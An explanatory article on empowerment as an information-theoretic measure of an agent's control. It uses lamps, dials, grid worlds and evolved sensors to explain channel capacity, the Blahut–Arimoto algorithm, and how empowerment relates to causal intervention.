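# Empowerment as a causal concept: control, variability, novelty and efficacy

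## What do empowerment, novelty and efficacy mean?

Empowerment, as a technical term, measures how much an agent's choice of action can determine what happens next. The agent can be a person, an animal, a robot or a simulated creature, since the definition requires only that it act and sense what follows. Three computer scientists proposed the measure in 2005, and it spread from artificial life into robotics and machine learning before developmental psychologists took it up. They want to know what children seek when they fiddle with things. It might be variety (novelty), the satisfaction of making something happen (efficacy), or the chance to choose among many results (empowerment).

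Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, distinguish empowerment, novelty and efficacy using three devices for operating a lamp. An ordinary two-way switch has two positions, each with its own fixed brightness. A rotary dimmer has many positions, also each with its own fixed brightness. The third device looks exactly like the dimmer but behaves like a wheel of fortune, producing an arbitrary brightness on every turn no matter how far the person turns the dial.

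An action is whatever the agent chooses to do, such as flipping the switch up or turning the dial to a quarter past. The outcome is the state of the world that follows, as the agent senses it. Controllability is how reliably an action determines its outcome. The switch and the dimmer have high controllability, while the wheel-of-fortune dial has none. Variability is how many different outcomes occur and how evenly they occur, so a dial that lands on medium brightness nineteen times in twenty has less variability than a dial whose outcomes are spread across the range.

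The switch offers efficacy, the reliable production of an effect by an action, however few effects are available. The wheel-of-fortune dial offers novelty, at least in one sense of that slippery word: its outcomes keep varying, whether or not anyone controls them. Empowerment is high only when many different outcomes are available and the agent can reliably choose among them, and of these devices only the dimmer manages both. Yiu and colleagues accordingly rank the dimmer as the most empowering and the wheel-of-fortune dial as the least. The plain switch comes in between, because a choice between two brightnesses is still a choice. (Information theory turns this ranking into a number of bits.)

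More settings do not always increase empowerment. If a worn dimmer wobbles so much that neighbouring settings give overlapping brightnesses, the person can count on only a few distinct brightnesses, however many settings the dial has.

Two more terms come from the fields that the psychologists want to connect. The first, intervention, comes from the theory of causation. Intervening on a variable means setting it from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. Suppose a sensor dims a hallway lamp whenever the sun comes up. The lamp and the sun then vary together, and an observer could predict either from the other. Someone who overrides the sensor and sets the lamp by hand will find that changing the lamp doesn't affect the sun. On the interventionist account of causation, which Yiu and colleagues adopt, one variable is causally related to another if an intervention that changed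 the first would also change the second. Ordinary actions are often interventions, but not always. A person who turns up the dimmer because the lamp has grown dim is responding to the variable they are setting, and an ideal intervention must not depend on that variable.

The second term, intrinsic reward, belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a learner tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and comes to favour the actions that earned more. In chess, the reward comes from winning. An intrinsic reward is one that the learner computes from its own experience rather than from an external goal like winning. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) uses animals to explain why such rewards are needed. An animal that touches a fire pulls away because it feels pain. It could never calculate how the burn affects its chances of survival, so pain takes the place of that calculation.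 But a well-fed animal in no pain still explores, so it must have other motives that do not depend on food or injury. Novelty and empowerment are two candidates for an intrinsic reward of this kind.

### Where the idea came from

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv wrote *Empowerment* (2005) in response to a problem with utility functions, the rules that rank situations for an artificial system. Designers had to write a new one for every system and every task. Living things seemed to have a harsher version of this problem, because a single wrong action can kill, and death alone seemed too sparse a signal to teach a small population how to behave in every situation. The three researchers guessed that organisms might have some general-purpose utility to guide them during their lives. It would have to be local, so that an organism could use it without a long history or knowledge of the whole world,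 and universal, so that it applied to any species.

The sugar concentration around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's social status and the money in a person's bank account are not universal measures, but a higher value of each means more options. A bacterium surrounded by sugar lives longer and can reach more places, a high-ranking chimpanzee has more choice of mates, and a person with money can do more things.

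They had two models for turning this into a general principle. The psychologist James Gibson had argued that animals normally perceive places in terms of what those places afford them, meaning what they can perceive and do there, rather than as geometry. The other model was the board game Othello, where strategy improved sharply once players discovered that, other things being equal, it is better to have more moves open to them, a measure known as mobility.

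Counting moves is not enough to measure control, because different actions can lead to the same result and the same action can lead to different results. In the companion paper *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), an agent with a hundred actions that all produce the same perceived result has no control over the world. An agent that can reliably bring about either of two states, and can tell them apart, has "two futures to choose from". The wheel-of-fortune dial has the opposite problem, because its results vary regardless of what the person does.

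Klyubin and colleagues count two results as different only if the agent can sense the difference. Turning a page with the left hand or the right leaves the same page showing, but the results differ because the reader feels and sees different things along the way. If a patient can make a particular neuron fire at will but never perceives the result, directly or indirectly, this adds nothing to the patient's empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon can observe it. *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), by the same group, describes empowerment as "the options available and visible to the organism". Empowerment is therefore narrower than influence, since a person who unknowingly changes a great deal has a lot of influence but gains no empowerment from those changes.

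Empowerment depends on what an agent could do, which may differ from what it does. Someone who leaves the dimmer at one setting all evening has as much empowerment as someone who keeps adjusting it. Salge and colleagues give the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even if they have no bottle to open and haven't worked out how their lives would go with or without it. They call this benefit preparedness. They add that empowerment identifies good situations once an agent knows how its surroundings work, but isn't designed to make the agent explore, so they regard it as a complement to curiosity rather than an alternative.

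Many dimmers have a knob that also works as a push switch. A person who has only ever pushed it can choose among many brightnesses but believes there are only two. Experienced empowerment is empowerment computed from what an agent has observed or believes. It can be too low, as here, or too high, as when someone trusts a dial that is actually random. Empowerment gain, a rise in empowerment, can come from installing a better dial, for example, or from finding out that the knob turns.

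*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) cites three forerunners of the Hertfordshire group. Oesterreich argued in 1979 that agents should act so that different actions have perceivably different outcomes, and von Foerster's maxim was that one should always act to increase the number of choices. Seligman argued in 1975 that people suffer psychologically when their actions seem to have random outcomes, as with the wheel-of-fortune dial, or outcomes that never vary, as with the dead switch.

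Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at Berkeley, brought the idea of empowerment to the study of causal learning. *Empowerment as Causal Learning, Causal Learning as Empowerment* (2024) starts from two problems with psychologists' otherwise good models of how children infer causes from evidence. The inference requires a search through far too many hypotheses, and the models do little to explain why children experiment so eagerly. Reinforcement learning does describe learners who act, but they typically act for external rewards. Empowerment seemed to connect the two approaches, because an agent that seeks it is rewarded when variation in its actions systematically produces parallel variation in outcomes. For example, a toddler who discovers that moving a stick moves whatever the stick touches can later use the stick to fetch a toy that is out of reach. Gopnik also makes the stronger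 claim that gaining empowerment leads to learning causes, and that learning causes leads to empowerment.

Yiu and colleagues, including Gopnik, studied the proposal in experiments with children and adults. More recently, *What Is Worth Representing?* (Dai, Gopnik and colleagues, 2026) extended empowerment to an agent's own models of the world. The paper keeps the usual description, in which empowerment is high when an agent can reach many states and reliably steer to the one it chooses, but adds that an agent is also empowered when it can reliably arrive at many different models by revising its own.

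### "Controllable" and "novel"

The word "controllable" is easy to misread in this literature. In Yiu and colleagues' experiments, participants put a star into one of a machine's several slots, and the machine puts out another star. One machine, which they call purely controllable, produces a star of the same size every time, whichever slot the participant uses. The result is reliable, but the choice of slot doesn't affect it. The agent with a hundred useless actions is in the same situation, and Klyubin and colleagues ascribe no control to it. Elsewhere, Yiu and colleagues describe controllability as actions reliably changing outcomes, which fits this machine only if using it is compared with leaving it alone.

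So "controllable" in these experiments is best read as "reliable", meaning that one can predict the outcome from the action. A machine can be reliable in this sense without giving the agent a choice of outcomes. The light switch is a slightly misleading stand-in for the one-size star machine, since a switch lets its user choose between two outcomes.

"Novelty" is harder to define because researchers use the word in different senses. Yiu and colleagues equate it with simple variability. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, use the dictionary sense, in which something is novel if the observer has not encountered it before. Recognising novelty in this sense requires a check against memory. They distinguish it from surprise, which arises when an observation conflicts with an expectation, and they criticise much of the literature for using the two words interchangeably.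 Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, stay close to the dictionary sense. In their simulations, a state is more novel the less often the agent has visited it. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026), a paper on exploration in fruit flies, is closer to Yiu and colleagues' usage. It connects novelty with a preference for varied sensation, regardless of how or why the sensation arose.

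Novelty can mean unfamiliarity or variability, and something can have one without the other. After a month with the wheel-of-fortune dial, its owner has seen every brightness it can produce, so it is no longer unfamiliar, but its outcomes vary as much as they did on the first day. Mantiuk and colleagues begin with a child who has two brand-new toys, one that lights up predictably at the press of a button and one that flickers at random. Both toys are novel in the sense of being unfamiliar, but only the flickering one is novel in the sense of being variable. We therefore can't infer whether people like unfamiliar things from whether they like random variety, or vice versa.

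### The political sense of the word

The word "empowerment" was already used in politics and development policy before 2005. Kabeer (1999), in *Resources, Agency, Achievements*, a paper on measuring women's empowerment, uses it for a process in which people gain the ability to make strategic life choices that others had denied them. Alsop (2005), in the World Bank conference paper *Empowerment*, uses it to mean increasing the capacity of people or groups to make purposive choices and turn those choices into the outcomes they want. One framework in the National Academies' *Women's Empowerment, Population Dynamics, and Socioeconomic Development* (2025) includes the ability to assert one's opinions and interests in ways that shape decisions.

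The resemblance to the technical term is not accidental, since Klyubin and colleagues point to the striving of people and states for money, power and control, and remark that seeking more of these is a reasonable choice for someone who does not know what to do. But the political definitions refer to what people want and, in Kabeer's case, to a history of exclusion, while the technical measure refers to neither. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) stress that the measure leaves out goals. They prove that an assistant that maximises a person's empowerment can choose an interface with broad influence over things irrelevant to every goal the person might have, and reject one that would let the person attain all of those goals.

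The same gap appears with a dimmer in a prison cell. If we count only the outcomes of the next action, a dial with fifty distinguishable brightnesses offers more than a door that the prisoner can open or leave shut. Looking many actions ahead changes the comparison, because the open door leads to everywhere the prisoner could then go. But the calculation still doesn't include what the prisoner wants.

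## How does empowerment combine control and variability in one number?

We need a common unit to compare a fifty-level dimmer with a door. Information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, uses the bit. A bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss, or in any yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a lamp has eight equally likely brightnesses, three such questions can identify the right one, each halving the remaining possibilities, so the uncertainty is 3 bits. For the prisoner's next action, the dimmer counts for about 5.6 bits and the door for 1.

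### From uncertainty to control

Entropy is the precise version of variability. Each outcome s has a probability p(s) and a surprise, log₂(1/p(s)), which grows by one bit whenever the probability halves. The entropy of the outcomes is their average surprise, weighted by how often each one occurs:

H(S) = Σ p(s) log₂(1/p(s))

If a dial produces eight brightnesses equally often, each has a surprise of 3 bits, so the entropy is 3 bits. If the dial instead lands on medium nineteen times in twenty and gives the same bright light the remaining time, the bright light has a surprise of 4.3 bits but is so rare that the entropy is only 0.29 bits. Entropy doesn't depend on how much the outcomes differ, so eight equally frequent brightnesses have the same entropy whether they are barely distinguishable or range from darkness to glare.

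Some of this uncertainty may disappear once we know what the agent did. To find out how much remains, take one action, calculate the entropy of the outcomes that follow it, and repeat for the other actions. The average, weighted by how often the agent takes each action, is the conditional entropy H(S|A). It is low when controllability is high. Subtracting it from the total gives the mutual information, which is how many bits the action tells us about the outcome:

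I(A;S) = H(S) − H(S|A)

The formula subtracts the variety that the agent does not control from the total variety of outcomes. The table applies it to six devices, assuming that the person chooses every position equally often. The ring dial has eight levels in a circle, and each turn is equally likely to land on the chosen level or the next one around the circle.

| Device | Outcome entropy (bits) | Entropy left once the action is known | Mutual information |
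|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable two-way switch | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reliable eight-level dial | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Eight-level dial with random results | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Dial stuck at one brightness | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy eight-level ring dial | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Switch that errs 11% of the time | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The random dial, the stuck dial and the one-size star machine all score zero. The person controls none of the random dial's variety, and the other two have no variety to control.

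The faulty switch works 89 times in 100 but gives only half as much control as a reliable one, because the person never knows which presses will fail. At an error rate of 50% it would give no control. Above 50% control increases again, and a switch that always does the opposite of its label gives a full bit, since a person who knows about the fault can allow for it. Mutual information measures how well the action predicts the outcome, regardless of the labels on the device. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove something similar about goals. If someone rewires an interface so that pursuing any goal brings about the outcome meant for a different one, the mutual information between the person's goals and the outcomes stays the same, even though the person now never gets the outcome they wanted.

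### Why a difference and not a product

Empowerment requires both variety and reliable choice. Subtracting H(S|A) from H(S) gives zero when either is missing, as multiplying the two factors would. H(S|A) can never be larger than H(S), because on average, learning the action can't make the outcome harder to predict. So both terms are zero when there is only one outcome, and they are equal when there is no control.

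Between the extremes, the two rules give different results. If reliability were a multiplier, a given amount of noise would remove a fixed share of the variety, however much variety there was. With subtraction, each bit of noise removes one bit of variety. The ring dial's wobble reduces 3 bits to 2, a loss of a third. The same wobble on a ring dial with 1,024 levels reduces 10 bits to 9, a loss of a tenth.

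Noise can also increase the first term, the outcome entropy. Suppose that the up position of a switch lights a red or an orange bulb at random, and the down position lights a blue or a green one. The outcome entropy is 2 bits, twice that of an ordinary switch, but H(S|A) is now 1 bit, so empowerment is still 1 bit. The person controls whether the light is warm or cold, but not its exact colour. This kind of randomness doesn't raise empowerment, and it lowers it only if it makes the outcomes of different actions overlap. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, a paper on measuring agency in AI systems, make the more general point that empowerment is highest when every action leads to its own separate set of observations, no matter how many observations each set contains.

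The ring dial is less reliable than the plain switch because half of its turns miss, yet its empowerment is twice as high. A person can still control the result by using only settings 1, 3, 5 and 7, which give levels 1 or 2, 3 or 4, 5 or 6, and 7 or 8 respectively. These pairs don't overlap, so the person can always choose which of the four the result falls in, which is more choice than a perfect switch offers. Variety can therefore outweigh noise, and ranking devices by empowerment will sometimes favor the less reliable one.

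### Guessing the action from the outcome

Mutual information is symmetric, which means that we can also calculate it by asking how well an observer could guess the action after seeing the outcome:

I(A;S) = H(A) − H(A|S)

H(A) is the variety of the actions, and H(A|S) is the uncertainty about which action the agent took once the outcome is known. This form shows what the agent loses when different actions have the same result. Suppose a lamp's dial has eight positions that work in pairs, so that there are only four brightnesses. The choice of position has an entropy of 3 bits, but someone who sees the lamp still can't tell which of two positions produced the light. That leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so the dial gives the agent 2 bits of empowerment. For the agent whose hundred actions all have one perceived result, the entropy of the actions is 6.6 bits, but the outcome removes none of it,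 so empowerment is zero.

The ring dial also loses 1 bit in this calculation, because any brightness could have come from either of two settings. So the second form gives the same total for a dial with duplicate positions and a dial with noise. In the first form they differ, because the dial with duplicates has 2 bits of variety and no noise, while the ring dial has 3 bits of variety and 1 bit of noise.

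The second form is often more practical. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) explains how a program can use it to estimate control from experience. The program learns to guess which action led from one state to the next, which is usually easier than predicting the next state because most environments have far fewer possible actions than possible next states. If its guesses are imperfect, they leave more uncertainty about the action than necessary, so the estimate of control is too low on average.

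### The best mixture of actions

Mutual information depends on the person's habits as well as on the device. If someone leaves a reliable dial at one setting all evening, H(A) is zero, so the mutual information is zero too. How often the person uses each setting also matters. Suppose an eight-position dial lights the room in one position and leaves it dark in the other seven. The mutual information is 0.54 bits if the person uses all eight positions equally often, and 1 bit if they divide their choices evenly between light and dark.

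Empowerment avoids this dependence by taking the largest mutual information that any mixture of actions could achieve:

Empowerment = max I(A;S), over all probability distributions p(a)

Shannon's name for this maximum is channel capacity. In his theory, a sender transmits a signal through a channel, such as a noisy telephone line, and a receiver gets something that may differ from what the sender transmitted. The capacity is the most information that the received signal can carry about the transmitted one. Klyubin and colleagues applied this to a single agent that is both sender and receiver. Its actions are the transmitted signal, its later sensor readings are the received signal, and the channel is everything in between, including the agent's own body. (They called capacity causal because it presupposes complete control over the input.)

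For all six devices in the table, choosing evenly is already the best policy, so the last column also gives their empowerment. Now consider a button that lights a lamp with probability one half when pressed, while the lamp stays dark if the button isn't pressed. Pressing slightly less than half the time is better here, because only pressing adds noise. If the person presses half the time, the lamp lights a quarter of the time, so the outcome entropy is 0.81 bits. Pressing leaves 1 bit of uncertainty and not pressing leaves none, so H(S|A) is 0.5 bits and the mutual information is 0.31 bits. If they press 40% of the time, the outcome entropy falls to 0.72 bits, but H(S|A) falls further, to 0.4 bits, and the mutual information reaches its maximum of 0.32 bits.

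Researchers usually find this maximum with an algorithm that Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut published independently in 1972. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm starts from some mixture of actions, typically an even one, and improves it step by step:

1. Calculate how often each outcome would occur under the current mixture.
2. Score each action by how distinctive its outcomes are. The score is the average, over the outcomes that follow the action, of log₂ of the outcome's probability after that action divided by its overall probability.
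3. Multiply the probability of each action by 2 raised to the power of its score, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
4. Go back to the first step, unless the estimated capacity has almost stopped changing.

In the button example, pressing scores 0.21 and not pressing scores 0.42 under the even mixture. The probability of pressing therefore falls to 46% in the next mixture and 44% in the one after that, and it approaches 40%. At 40%, both actions score 0.32, which is the capacity. Salge and colleagues warn that the starting mixture must give every action some chance, because each update multiplies the previous probability, so an action that starts at zero stays at zero.

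When every action has one certain outcome, the algorithm is unnecessary. H(S|A) is zero and the best mixture makes all the reachable outcomes equally likely, so empowerment is log₂ of the number of outcomes the agent can reach and tell apart. Many early simulations used worlds like this.

### Choices that change the answer

The definition doesn't specify several things, so two researchers can correctly calculate different values for the same agent in the same place.

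One choice is how many steps to look ahead. Klyubin and colleagues defined n-step empowerment by treating a sequence of n actions as a single action and reading the sensor at the end. In their grid-world simulation, an agent on an endless grid could move in four directions or stay put, and its sensor registered its position. It could reach 5 squares in one step, 13 in two, and in general 2n² + 2n + 1 in n steps. The 3,125 possible sequences of five actions end on only 61 different squares, so five-step empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits.

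On an endless grid, every starting square has the same empowerment. In a 10 × 10 maze, one-step empowerment ranged from 1 bit in a dead end, where the agent could only stay or leave, to 2.32 bits in an open square. Ten-step empowerment ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits, and the agent could reach 85 of the 100 squares from the best one. The ten-step values were highest in squares with a short average distance to the rest of the maze, although nobody had programmed the agent to look for central places. The researchers noted that this relationship would break down if a predator entered the maze. A dead agent gets the same result from every action, so squares near the predator would lose empowerment even though their distances to other squares stayed the same.

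The number of steps also limits what can affect the result. For example, an object that takes the agent six steps to reach does not affect five-step empowerment.

Empowerment depends just as much on what the sensor registers. Klyubin and colleagues put a box on the endless grid and let the agent push it. When the sensor registered the box's position, five-step empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because the agent could now reach the same square with the box in different positions. When the sensor didn't register the box's position, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, as if there were no box. A box that the agent couldn't move lowered empowerment slightly, to 5.86 bits at worst, because it blocked some routes.

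When the sensor takes its reading can affect empowerment even more than the box does. If the outcome is the agent's whole path across the empty grid instead of just its final square, each of the 3,125 action sequences has a different outcome, and five-step empowerment nearly doubles to 11.6 bits.

Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *Scaling Empowered Agents* how this choice affects behaviour. They trained a simulated four-legged "ant" in a walled arena with a ball. When they calculated empowerment over all 42 variables describing the ant and the ball, the ant learned to walk to the middle of the arena, away from the walls. When they used only the ball's position, it learned to walk to the ball. The ant could sense the same things in both versions. The researchers restricted the variables because an agent can otherwise score highly by disturbing unimportant things that it controls. Wilson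 and colleagues had a related problem with a standard maze simulation, where the sensor combined position, reward and context into 24 possible observations. Every action led to different observations from the start, so empowerment was already at its maximum and could not be used to measure what the agent had learned. They suggest calculating it only over the kinds of observation that the agent has preferences about. That would make the measure more relevant to the agent's goals but would give up some of the independence from goals that the Hertfordshire researchers wanted.

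Empowerment also depends on how finely the outcomes are divided. A smoothly turning dimmer has infinitely many positions, and if both the lamp and the observer were perfectly precise, its empowerment would be infinite. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) points out that heat and sensor noise always limit physical systems to some finite resolution, and proposes stating that resolution as part of the definition. In simulations, researchers have to choose the resolution. For *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin and colleagues simulated a pole hinged to the top of a cart, with ten pushes to the left or right, and divided the pole's final angle into 101 equal bins. There were 1,024 possible sequences of pushes but only 101 possible outcomes, so empowerment could not exceed 6.66 bits. Finer bins would have raised that limit.

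The pole simulation still gave sensible results. Once the pole leaned past a critical angle, no sequence of pushes could affect where it ended up, and empowerment dropped to zero. A controller that always chose the push leading to the state with higher empowerment kept the pole upright, although nobody had given it that task. Empowerment was up to 0.07 bits higher when the pole was leaning but swinging back towards the vertical than when it was upright. The controller balanced the pole anyway because it could not reach those states and stay in them.

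Finer divisions don't always help. An observer of the ring dial who can only tell levels 1 and 2 from levels 3 and 4, and so on, loses nothing, because the four odd settings still provide 2 bits and the finer distinctions contained only noise. Dai and colleagues gave a similar trade-off to 70 people, who investigated how the properties of several flasks affected one another. At each step, participants chose coarse, medium or fine readings. Finer readings distinguished more values but were noisier. Participants chose medium readings 43% of the time, fine ones 38% and coarse ones 19%. The preference for medium is modest, and Dai and colleagues explain it by people's control over their own models, not by empowerment in the ordinary sense. But the task shows that the best resolution for achieving a goal need not be the highest.

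Finally, empowerment can depend on whether the agent must fix its actions in advance (open-loop empowerment) or can respond to what happens along the way (closed-loop empowerment). Suppose each press of a button has a 50% chance of toggling a lamp between dark and lit. The lamp starts dark, and a person can press the button up to twice. If they must decide beforehand, a second press doesn't help, because it is as likely to put the lamp out as to light it. The lamp is lit half the time after either one press or two, so empowerment is 0.32 bits, the same as for the earlier button. If they can watch the lamp, they can stop as soon as it lights and press again if it doesn't. They can then light it three times in four, which raises empowerment to 0.56 bits.

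Closed-loop empowerment can't be lower than open-loop empowerment, because an agent that can respond to events can also ignore them. In 2013, Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios while making the calculation much harder, and most earlier work had used open-loop action sequences. Recent papers have moved towards the closed-loop version. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use it because people see what is happening as they act. They measure it with directed information, a variant of mutual information that adds up, step by step, how much information the actions so far provide about the next state, given what has already happened. *Scaling Empowered Agents* replaces action sequences with skills, which are ways of behaving that respond to events, such as dribbling a ball towards one corner.

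### An early simulation: evolving a sensor

Since empowerment depends on both the body and its surroundings, Klyubin and colleagues wondered whether it could guide the evolution of a body. In a 2005 experiment, they placed a source at the centre of an endless grid, whose signal weakened with the square of the distance. A simulated creature could stay still or move one square in any of four directions. Its sensor consisted of up to 20 detectors at fixed positions around its body, all within a square 21 cells wide. The sensor's reading identified the detector with the strongest signal.

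An evolutionary algorithm then searched for good arrangements of detectors. It started with five random sensors, made copies of the best ones with detectors added or removed, and kept the five best among the parents and offspring. A sensor's fitness was the creature's four-step empowerment, minus a penalty of 0.001 for each detector. The search ran at least ten times, for 1,000 generations each, at several distances from the source.

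At the source, the best sensors gave 4.322 bits, or log₂ 20, the most that a sensor with 20 possible readings could provide. The creature could reach 41 squares in four moves, so a perfect position sensor would have given 5.36 bits. Ten squares east of the source the value was the same, but it fell to 3.248 bits at 20 squares east and to 2.807 bits, or seven distinguishable results, at 20 squares east and 20 north. From far away, four small moves make little difference to where the signal is strongest.

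The arrangement of the sensors also changed with distance from the source. Near the source, the sensors formed a two-dimensional cluster, from which the creature could tell roughly how far it was from the source and in which direction, although the fitness rule referred to neither. In the 2008 paper, the researchers moved the starting point outwards one square at a time, and at 12 squares the best arrangement switched from a cluster to a thin arc that registered only direction. Arcs had already appeared in the evolving populations at shorter distances, but clusters had outperformed them there.

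The team also reversed the experiment, evolving the set of moves while keeping fixed a sensor with 16 possible readings. Near the source, four kinds of move were enough to reach the sensor's maximum of 4 bits. Farther out, empowerment fell to 2.807 bits, but it returned to 4 bits at every location they tested when they allowed longer jumps.

These results show that selecting for empowerment can fit a body to its surroundings without anyone specifying what a good body looks like. They don't show that natural selection favors empowerment, because the researchers made empowerment the measure of fitness. As a better test, Salge and colleagues suggest evolving creatures for some other purpose and checking whether their empowerment rises anyway. The 2005 paper also gives an example in which a trait can increase empowerment without being useful. If an animal lived in total darkness and eyes had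 any disadvantage, selection for empowerment would remove them. But if the animal could produce a flash of light, selection would keep both the flash and the eyes, whether or not flashing helped the animal.

### Potential control and exercised control

Empowerment measures the control an agent could exercise. The control it does exercise is measured by the mutual information between the actions it takes and their outcomes, which can never exceed its empowerment. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) call these two quantities potential and effective empowerment. In their example, a hiker on a mountain peak with many trails leading down has high potential empowerment. Staying at the peak preserves it, while taking a trail exercises it and leaves the hiker with fewer options.

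The trained agents in *Scaling Empowered Agents* behave in both ways. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm can't calculate the exact capacity with so many variables, so the researchers trained one part of the system to learn distinguishable skills from many starting points and used its success as a lower estimate of the empowerment at each point. A second part learned to move to places where the estimate was high. In the task with the ball, the agent first accrued empowerment, in the paper's terms, when the second part took the ant to the ball and kept it there. The agent then spent that empowerment by using the skills to kick the ball in different directions.

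Wilson and colleagues credit Daniel Polani with an example from football. A player with the ball has great potential control over where it goes next. In front of an open goal, however, a player who wants to score has only one option. Exercised control, applied strictly, is therefore a strange measure of agency. A simulated agent that always knows how to get the cheese it wants, and always gets it, exercises zero bits of control because its actions never vary.

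The distinction between exercised and potential control matters for psychology. Yiu and colleagues describe a system that seeks empowerment as rewarded both for varying its actions and for making outcomes depend on them. This fits exercised control, which is zero for an agent that never varies what it does. Potential control gives an agent a reason to get to the dimmer but no reason to turn it once the agent knows how it works. A child who keeps turning a dial might be exercising control for its own sake or still finding out how much control there is.

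### Actual and experienced empowerment

Actual empowerment uses the true probability of each outcome after each action, and experienced empowerment uses the agent's own estimate. Wilson and colleagues call these objective and subjective empowerment. (They use "actual empowerment" for exercised control, which is confusing, because Salge and colleagues had already used that phrase to contrast an agent's real empowerment with its own estimate.)

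If the dimmer with the push switch has eight reliable levels, a person who has only ever pushed it has at least 3 bits of actual empowerment but only 1 bit of experienced empowerment. Someone who mistakes the wheel-of-fortune dial for such a dimmer has 0 bits of actual empowerment and 3 bits of experienced empowerment.

An agent can also understand perfectly how a device works but not know everything about its current state. For example, a staircase lamp may have a switch at each end of the stairs. Moving the lower switch up turns the lamp on if the upper switch is down, and off if the upper switch is up. Someone who doesn't know the position of the upper switch, and thinks both positions equally likely, can't predict what "up" will do, so their experienced empowerment is zero. Once they know the position, it rises to 1 bit. Salge and colleagues state the general rule that knowing more about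 the current situation never lowers empowerment on average, and can raise it.

Wilson and colleagues simulated an agent in a T-shaped maze with cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other, placed at random. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that reveals where the cheese is. Once it enters either arm, it is trapped and keeps observing the same thing whatever it does. At the start, left and right are each equally likely to lead to cheese or a shock, so the agent can't predict any difference between them. It has only two distinguishable choices, an arm or the cue, and its empowerment is 1 bit. Entering an arm reduces its empowerment to 0, while visiting the cue raises it to log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, because all three actions then have different and predictable results.

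The increase after the cue comes from learning, since the cheese hasn't moved. An observer who knew where the cheese was would have calculated 1.585 bits from the start. The researchers gave the agent correct beliefs about how the maze worked, so the example illustrates the calculation but isn't evidence about how well real learners judge their own control.

Wilson and colleagues also describe true empowerment, which is what an agent can really do, given its beliefs and preferences. Actual empowerment overstates this if a person hasn't discovered that the knob turns, and experienced empowerment overstates it if they trust a random dial. Wilson and colleagues say they have no operational definition of true empowerment.

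## Is empowerment a measure of causation?

Klyubin and colleagues called channel capacity causal because it requires complete control over the input, in contrast to mutual information, which they called "acausal" because it is symmetric. They were right about control, but taking the maximum does not make the measure causal. When calculated properly, empowerment measures the total effect that an agent's choices could have on what the agent later senses. That is a causal quantity, but many causes have no effect of that kind, and some very important ones score close to zero.

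### A habit and an outcome that share a cause

Suppose that a woman wears sunglasses on nine sunny mornings in ten and on one cloudy morning in ten. Her neighbour's fountain runs on a solar panel, so it works on every sunny morning and never on a cloudy one. The woman doesn't know about the panel. If half the mornings are sunny, 100 of them look like this:

| | Fountain runs | Fountain is still |
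|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 45 | 5 |
| No sunglasses | 5 | 45 |

The mutual information between the sunglasses and the fountain is 0.53 bits, slightly more than for the switch that errs 11% of the time. Sunshine is a common cause of both, or a confounder, but these figures alone are also consistent with the sunglasses controlling the fountain somewhat unreliably.

Now suppose that she tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to wear them. Her choice no longer depends on the weather, but the fountain still does. The fountain now runs on half of the mornings with sunglasses and half of those without, so the mutual information is zero. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has a notation for the difference. The probability of an outcome when we observe an action is p(s|a), and the probability when someone sets the action from outside is p(s|do(a)). For a running fountain given sunglasses,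 the first is 0.9 and the second is 0.5.

Maximizing over mixtures of actions would not have exposed the mistake. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm would return 0.53 bits for the table above, because an even mixture is already the best one for those figures. The algorithm also works when cause and effect are swapped. For a reliable eight-level dimmer, one could tabulate the dial's position for each brightness of the lamp and get a capacity of 3 bits from brightness to dial, even though dimming the lamp by some other means does not turn the dial.

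Capacity is causal only if the probabilities describe what would happen if the agent set its actions freely. Klyubin and colleagues make this assumption explicitly. Their diagram of ordinary behaviour has an arrow from the sensor to the action, because agents respond to what they sense. To define empowerment, they imagine an agent with "free will" and redraw the diagram with no arrows into its actions. Pearl represents an intervention in the same way.

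Polani, one of the three, later worked on the general problem with the mathematician Nihat Ay. Their paper *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (2006) compares it to tracking the water in a river by adding a dye that the river doesn't normally contain and looking for it downstream. Random actions can serve as the dye because they have no earlier connection with anything else. The comparison is imperfect because information flows don't add up as water flows do, so the dye alters what it is supposed to measure. Ay and Polani's measure, information flow, is mutual information calculated with interventional probabilities instead of observed ones.

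One of their examples shows that correlation can suggest a cause that doesn't exist and miss one that does. Two devices copy a coin toss. The copies share 1 bit of mutual information, but no information flows between them. A third device compares the copies and outputs 0 if they agree and 1 if they differ. It always outputs 0, so an observer finds no correlation between the coin and the output. Yet if someone holds one copy fixed, the coin completely determines the output, and the flow from the coin to the output is 1 bit.

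In a second example, even perfect observational data can't determine the information flow. The third device might always match the first copy, or it might do so only when the two copies agree and otherwise pick 0 or 1 at random. Since the copies always agree without intervention, both versions produce identical data. But if someone holds the second copy fixed and varies the first, the flow from the first copy to the device is 1 bit in the first version and 0.31 bits in the second.

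### What counts as an intervention

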